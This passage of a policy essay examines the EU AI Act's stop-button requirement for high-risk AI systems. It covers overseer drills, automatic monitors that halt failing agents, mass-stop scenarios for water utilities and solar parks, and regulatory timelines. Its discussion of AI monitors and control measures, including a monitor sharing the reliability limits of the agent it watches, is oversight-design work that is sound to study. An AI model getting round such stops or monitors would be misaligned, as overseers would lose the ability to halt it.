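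People who have seen a system fail may also be quicker to stop it. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found that users sometimes stopped an agent before it had made a mistake, particularly in tasks they had needed to repeat because of earlier errors. Most overseers of a reliable system will rarely see it fail, so they need drills to get that experience. Green is right that training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and people are probably more alert in a drill than during routine work.

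The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests making users think slowly and deliberately to counter automation bias. An overseer with eight minutes can't do much slow thinking during the emergency. The company can do that thinking beforehand by agreeing on written limits at which she must stop the system and a lower level of concern at which she may stop it without asking anyone.

When no person could act in time, the system needs an automatic stop. A float switch that cuts the pumps when the reservoir is nearly full works at any hour and doesn't depend on the faulty level sensor. For software agents, *Learn then Bet* (2026) proposes monitors that look for signs such as two tool errors in a row or a repeated action that has already failed. Once enough signs accumulate, the monitor can end the run or hand the task to a more capable model, and the method limits how often it intervenes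 by mistake. A deployer under Article 14 could instead have the monitor pause the agent and call the overseer.

The overseer then reviews the stop and decides whether to restart the system. This suits people much better than trying to react as fast as a machine, because the overseer can take 20 minutes to decide while everything is in a safe state. But an automatic stop shouldn't replace the button, since it reacts only to problems its designers thought of. The monitor can also fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that a monitor which is itself an AI agent has the same reliability limits as the agents it supervises, so designers need to make sure the two don't fail together.

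Finally, the overseer needs protection if she stops a system that turns out to have been working properly. The Act requires deployers to support their overseers but doesn't expressly protect overseers from discipline after an unnecessary stop. A deployer can promise in writing not to punish anyone for a stop made in good faith, and put the same promise in its contracts with outside staff. It should judge each stop by what the overseer could see at the time.

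Reporting requirements should also not discourage overseers from stopping the system. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after overriding an AI may not override it if they think they couldn't explain the decision well. A deployer could ask the overseer for only a two-line report after a stop and have somebody else investigate. It could also review a sample of alerts after which the overseer let the system continue, so that decisions not to intervene are checked too.

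## Would it work if many systems had to be stopped at once?

Article 14 would help only one system at a time, because it lets each deployer's overseers halt their own system but creates no way to stop them all together. If the same fault appeared in hundreds of systems, someone at each deployer would have to notice it and press a button, unless the company that supplies the software acted for all of them. Authorities can order a system out of use, but their procedures can take days or months. Stopping many systems at once can also cause harm, especially on the electricity grid.

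### One bad update in 300 waterworks

A software company sells an AI controller that runs pumps and keeps water mains from bursting. Three hundred utilities in 12 EU countries use it by 2028. One night at 2 a.m., the company sends out an update that makes the AI misread a common type of pressure sensor and pump too hard.

At 2.40 an overseer at one utility sees the pressure climbing and presses stop. Her pumps return to a fixed schedule, so the stop function has worked as intended. The other 299 controllers keep running. Some utilities don't use that type of sensor, and at others one person is watching too many systems to notice the problem before a street floods.

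The overseer has no duty to warn the other utilities, and probably doesn't know which ones they are. She may not suspect the software, because a broken sensor would look much the same on her screen. Article 26 requires her employer to report a suspected risk to the provider, so the provider is likely to be the first to see a pattern, perhaps after calls from three countries.

Her quick reaction may also keep the case out of the incident statistics. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. Because she prevented the main from bursting, none of these occurred. If the utility treats the episode as a sensor fault, nobody outside the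 utility will hear about it.

The provider can act on behalf of all the utilities. Under the European Commission's *Article 20* text, a provider with reason to consider that its high-risk system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the controllers accept remote updates, the provider could restore the previous version in all 300 utilities within minutes. This is the closest the Act comes to a way of stopping every system at once, but it depends on the provider recognising its own mistake in the middle of the night. The duty takes effect on the same dates as the stop button requirement, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20* page.

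Article 20 doesn't mention a safe state. A provider that disabled the controllers by cancelling their licences could leave 300 sets of pumps without commands. The words "as appropriate" should rule that out, and it would be sensible for the remote command to trigger the same fallback as the local button. The provider needs to design and test this beforehand, because it won't have time during an emergency to check which utilities have outdated fixed schedules.

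If the fault lies in a general-purpose model that the software company rents from an AI developer, Article 20 does not bind the developer, because the developer is not the provider of the pump controller. The software company can switch to its fallback and ask for help. If it thinks the developer has broken the rules for general-purpose models, it can also complain to the European Commission through the channel described in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A complaint may help with the next update but won't stop the pumps.

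### How quickly can the authorities act?

The Act gives several parties the power or duty to act against a faulty system, and their deadlines differ enormously.

| Who acts | What they can or must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer | Halt the deployer's own system | None set |
| Deployer | Suspend use; inform the provider and the authority | Inform without undue delay |
| Provider | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a non-compliant system | Immediately |
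| Provider | Report a serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days at most |
| National authority | Take measures after the report | 7 days |
| National authority | Require corrective action after finding a breach | At most 15 working days for the operator to comply |
| Commission | Decide a dispute over a national measure | 6 months |
| Commission | Request that a general-purpose model be restricted, withdrawn or recalled | None set |

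The European Commission's *Article 73* text sets reporting periods that start when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious incidents. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. Official action could therefore come as late as the ninth day for an irreversible disruption, and as late as the 22nd for flood damage to 60 houses.

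These are maximum times, and the provider may send an incomplete report first. But most water and power failures can be repaired, so if a town lost its water and had it back by evening, a provider could argue that the disruption wasn't "irreversible" and the two-day limit didn't apply. If nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged, it could argue that there was no serious incident at all.

Some incidents will be reported under other EU laws instead. When a provider of an Annex III system already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* explains that companies should report all other incidents in those sectors under the sectoral rules. This could be faster for infrastructure, because the cybersecurity and resilience directives call for a first warning within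 24 hours. But the authority that receives the warning may not be the one that supervises AI, and it may record a pump failure without identifying who provided the software that ran the pumps.

To preserve evidence, the provider must also tell the authorities before it carries out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This shouldn't delay an emergency repair, because the rule concerns investigations and requires only notice, not permission. A provider would still be wise to save a copy of the faulty version before replacing it.

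An authority can act before an incident occurs. If it has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk, it must evaluate the system and, if it finds a breach, require the operator to fix, withdraw or recall it. The European Commission's *Article 79* text allows the operator at most 15 working days, or less where product law sets a shorter period. If the operator does too little, the authority imposes provisional measures in its own country and notifies the other member states. If neither another authority nor the Commission objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and authorities elsewhere must restrict the system too. If one does object, the Commission has six months from the notification to decide.

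Authorities can act before the three months are up. Another country's authority can start its own evaluation on the day it hears of the problem, and EU product safety law separately requires authorities to deal with products that present a serious risk. But with 300 utilities in 12 countries, at least 12 authorities each have to reach their own conclusion. The AI Office can't decide for them, because AI in critical infrastructure is outside its exclusive powers. If an authority can't get information about the model, it may ask the AI Office, which has up to 30 days to supply it under the European Commission's *Article 75* text.

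Article 79 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* page. An authority can't use it to penalise a missing stop function, since Article 14 doesn't yet bind anyone.

Some faults appear only when many systems act together. If 50,000 battery controllers all learned that electricity is cheapest at 3.15 and started charging in the same second, each might still comply with the Act and be harmless by itself. Under Article 82, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an authority can require changes to a high-risk system that presents a risk even though it complies. The provider then has to correct every such system it has sold in the EU. An authority could reasonably use this power against synchronised behaviour, but someone would first have to look at the systems together, and no overseer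 is in a position to do that.

### Models that companies have already downloaded

Under Article 93, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the availability of the model itself, withdraw it or recall it, where this is necessary and appropriate. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. It can also evaluate the model, though Article 93 doesn't require an evaluation before a recall request. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine.

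If the model runs only on the developer's servers, such a request could be very effective, because the developer can shut off access for every customer within seconds. But such a sudden shutoff may cause problems if 300 waterworks have no fallback ready.

Many developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run the model. The developer can take down the download page to keep the model from new users, but it can't delete the copies companies already have and generally doesn't know who has them. Article 93 is addressed to the model's provider, so the Commission can't use it to order a water utility in Portugal to delete its copy.

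A company that builds a high-risk pump controller from downloaded weights is the provider of that controller and must supply a stop function. A national authority can order the company to withdraw the controller, but it has to find the company first. The provider's technical documentation should describe the third-party models it used, but the Act's registers don't seem to require the model's name, so an authority searching for every system based on one faulty model might have to ask providers one by one. Adding the name to the registers would be an easy improvement, but it wouldn't help authorities find the many systems that aren't high-risk and so aren't registered.

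The lack of a common stop for downloaded weights has advantages. Nobody can switch off every user by mistake, and a utility with its own copy keeps running if the developer goes bankrupt, suffers a cyberattack or falls out with a European government. Its overseers can also stop the system without the developer's help.

### How many sites can the grid lose at once?

Generation and consumption on an electricity grid have to match from second to second. When a large power station fails, the frequency falls below its normal 50 hertz, and a reserve of power stations and batteries automatically makes up the difference. This reserve typically responds within 30 seconds, according to the *Load Frequency Control Annual Report 2025* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Slower reserves then take over and are meant to restore the frequency within 15 minutes. Operators in continental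 Europe try to keep the frequency from settling more than 0.2 hertz from 50, and from deviating by more than 0.8 hertz even briefly.

For years, the operators set the fast reserve at 3,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of two or three large nuclear reactors. Article 153 of Regulation (EU) 2017/1485 defines this as the "reference incident" for continental Europe. A regulators' paper published by Spain's CNMC confirms that the reserve has to cope with a sudden loss of 3,000 MW of consumption as well as of generation.

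The 3,000 MW figure is now a minimum. *Assumptions and methodology for a probabilistic FCR dimensioning* (2025), published by the Italian energy regulator ARERA, describes the new method. The operators start with 3,000 MW and simulate at least 200 years of disturbances. If the reserve is insufficient more than once in 20 years, they add 100 MW and run the simulation again. They repeat the exercise every two years. An amendment applied on 18 December 2025 replaced the old rule in the operators' agreement with this method, according to ENTSO-E's *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves*.

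The number of AI-controlled sites that would use up a 3,000 MW reserve is

number of sites = 3,000 MW ÷ output lost at each site

| Type of site (illustrative) | Output or consumption lost at each | Sites that use up the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Home battery | 5 kilowatts | 600,000 |
| Small wind farm | 5 MW | 600 |
| Solar park | 20 MW | 150 |
| Large data centre | 100 MW | 30 |

Stopping a 151st solar park at full output would exceed the reserve. If clouds kept the parks at 60% of capacity, it would take 250 of them to use it up. But the operators don't hold the reserve for AI failures, and some of it may already be in use. If a power station has just tripped and taken up 1,000 MW, stopping 100 parks at full output would use up the rest. Stopping solar parks and stopping data centres would push the frequency in opposite directions, but there is no guarantee that a fault would hit the right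 mixture of both.

Suppose 400 solar parks of 20 MW each use the same AI controller. On a sunny day they produce 8,000 MW in total. The provider discovers that the latest version is faulty, and all 400 parks have to stop using it.

| How the parks stop | Largest sudden loss | Within a 3,000 MW reserve? |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, with output falling to zero | 8,000 MW | No |
| In four groups of 100, 15 minutes apart | 2,000 MW | Yes, if slower reserves replace each group in time |
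| All at once, with a fallback that lowers output by a tenth | 800 MW | Yes |

The staggered stop keeps 1,000 MW in reserve for other failures. But it leaves the last hundred parks under a faulty controller for 45 minutes, and the grid still has to replace 8,000 MW in under an hour, which might not be possible on many days.

The fallback in the last row works better. The stop disconnects the AI, and a simple local controller keeps each park producing roughly what the sunlight allows. The fallback could lower output by an average of 37.5% per park before the total loss reached 3,000 MW. A provider that tests its stop function at a single park would not notice the difference, because losing 20 MW barely affects the grid. "A halt in a safe state" should include the state of the grid when every customer presses stop at once, and only the provider knows how many customers it has.

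Germany has already had to change a rule that could have shut down many solar installations at once. The rule required them to disconnect when the grid frequency reached 50.2 hertz, which made sense when there were few of them. By about 2011 there were so many that a single disturbance could have cut off several thousand megawatts simultaneously. Germany then began a programme to refit roughly 300,000 installations so that they would reduce output gradually or disconnect at different frequencies. The installations did not use AI, and the risk arose even though each one was working as instructed.

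The reserve calculation also gives only an upper limit, because a smaller loss can still bring down a grid. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power almost completely. Grid operators first estimated that generators in southern Spain with a combined output of about 2,200 MW disconnected within 20 seconds. This was less than the reference incident, but voltage was rising, and as it rose further, more generators disconnected to prevent damage. The system collapsed at about 12.33, within 27 seconds of the first of these disconnections, and Spain's transmission network was not fully restored until about four the next morning.

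The blackout shows that where sites are can matter as much as how many there are, so 110 solar parks in one region could be more dangerous than 150 spread across a continent. It also shows how little a stop button can do after a cascade has begun, since even an overseer who noticed the first disconnection immediately would not have had time to phone a colleague. AI did not cause the blackout, so it isn't evidence of how AI behaves.

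### What a stop for many systems could look like

Financial markets have rules for a wider stop. Under Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, an investment firm that trades by algorithm must be able to immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". The firm's compliance staff must have access to it or be in constant contact with somebody who does. Trading venues need a kill function as well, so an exchange can cancel a member's orders if the member can't.

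Under Article 14, if a utility's overseer can't stop its pump controller, no equivalent of the exchange has a duty to stop it for her. A similar arrangement for AI could require the provider to keep a way to trigger each customer's fallback when the customer asks or an authority orders it.

A failure at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, showed in 2012 why such a function has to be ready in advance. In late July the firm installed new software on seven of its eight servers and missed the eighth. When trading opened on 1 August, old code on that server started sending unwanted orders. In about 45 minutes the firm made more than four million trades and lost over $460 million. Its engineers intervened by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers send unwanted orders too.

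Knight's failure concerned one firm and ordinary software, so it can't show how hundreds of operators would cope. Trading is also easier to halt than a water supply, because a firm can cancel unexecuted orders and a stock exchange can close for the afternoon. But the engineers' mistake would be just as easy to make with AI. People who don't yet understand a fault need a way to stop the system without diagnosing it first, and rolling back an update assumes that the update caused the fault.

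The EU probably shouldn't require a single switch for all systems. Anyone who controlled it or stole the password could deliberately remove 8,000 MW of solar power, and an official acting in good faith could do so by accident. A common warning with local stops seems safer. The provider would send every customer an authenticated message, and each site would move to its own fallback after a random delay of a few minutes. The overseer could bring the move forward or, with a good reason, postpone it. The delay can be short for sites whose fallback keeps output steady. This arrangement needs no new authority, but the provider has to plan it before the first bad update.

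### Getting everything working again

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows, and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had crashed by then. These were fewer than 1% of all Windows computers, but many were in airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days.

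CrowdStrike withdrew the update in little more than an hour, which protected computers that had not yet received it. But most of the computers that had crashed couldn't download a repair because they couldn't start. Technicians often had to go to each machine and delete a file by hand. Some machines also needed a recovery key to unlock their disks, and some organisations had stored those keys on computers that had crashed. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of the affected software was running again by 29 July, ten days after the faulty update.

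The CrowdStrike outage was in effect an unplanned mass stop with no fallback. It is a good test of recovery but not of detection, because a blue screen is an obvious fault, whereas a faulty AI controller may keep running and give plausible readings for days. CrowdStrike's product was also not an AI system whose provider had designed a safe state under Article 14. A water utility whose pumps had returned to a fixed schedule would have far more time to recover than an airline with blank screens at the gate.

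A utility that stopped many systems at once would still need a plan for restarting them. If 400 pumping stations each required a visit, and five crews could each handle eight stations a day, the restart would take ten working days. During that time the fallback would have to cope with a heatwave, a burst main or whatever else happened. Restarting remotely avoids the visits, but the utility has to be sure that the corrected version works, because a second bad update would mean stopping the stations again. Restarting a tenth of the stations first and waiting a day would catch many mistakes. On the grid, restarting solar parks needs as much care as stopping them, since 400 reconnecting together could add thousands of megawatts in seconds.

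### Can the stop work without other AI?

The overseer may see only the button on her screen, not the other systems that the stop depends on. Her command might pass through a cloud service, security software that uses AI to block unusual logins, and a network that uses AI to direct traffic. An engineer might use an AI assistant to find the right valve settings for the fallback, and an AI coding tool to check the new version before the restart. If these tools depend on the same model as the pump controller, a fault in that model or an order to withdraw it could disable the controller and the tools for dealing with it at the same time.

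Facebook's outage in October 2021, which did not involve AI, shows how a failure can also disable the tools needed to fix it. A mistake during maintenance cut the company's data centres off from the internet for about six hours. It also disabled many of the internal tools that engineers used to fix outages, so the company had to send people to the buildings, where security measures slowed them. In the Iberian blackout, mobile phone service failed in many places as masts ran out of backup power. A utility that planned to direct its manual fallback by mobile phone would have had trouble reaching its staff.

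Article 14 does not expressly require the stop command to work without AI. Recital 73 comes close by calling, where appropriate, for constraints that "the system itself" cannot override, but that wording does not cover a different AI system that carries the command. Article 15 says that backup or fail-safe plans may help make a high-risk system robust, but does not require them to be independent of AI. A provider could therefore probably comply while routing its stop command through an AI service, provided the stop worked in tests.

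No one seems to have formally proposed adding such a rule to the Act, but process safety engineers settled a very similar question long ago. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in plants such as refineries, requires designers to keep the ordinary control system separate enough that its failure can't compromise the safety function. If the two systems share a part, one fault can both cause the danger and disable the protection against it. An AI-free stop path would apply the same reasoning to the wires and logins between the overseer and the pump.

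The main objection is cost. The French Presidency argued for adding "and proportionate" to Article 14 because the technical requirements should not be excessive, and providers could fairly repeat that argument. If a separate local switch cost €3,000, a utility with 400 pumping stations would pay €1.2 million, plus the cost of testing the switches and keeping enough staff to reach them. A strict rule might also be impossible to follow. Telecoms companies increasingly use AI to run their networks, so a utility that sends any command by phone line or internet may be relying on AI without knowing it.

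This objection seems convincing for recruitment software. If the stop takes an extra hour because a cloud service is down, somebody can unplug the mail server. The case for separation is much stronger for pumps, transformers and solar parks, but it doesn't justify a complete ban on AI in the path. It would be enough if each site could reach its safe state and stay there using only local equipment and people, and if the stop didn't depend on the model it is meant to stop. The loss-of-signal design used for the traffic lights meets most of these requirements cheaply, because a failure anywhere in the network starts the fallback instead of blocking it. Where many sites share a network, the fallback also needs to keep output steady. Otherwise, a cloud outage could itself cause a simultaneous stop that the grid can't absorb.

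A utility can test its dependence on outside AI services without waiting for the law to require it. On a quiet morning, it could block every connection to those services and ask the night shift's least experienced overseer to stop the controller, run the pumps on the fallback until noon and start the controller again. This could reveal problems that a test of the button alone would miss, such as an overseer who can't log in or instructions that are only available through a chatbot.
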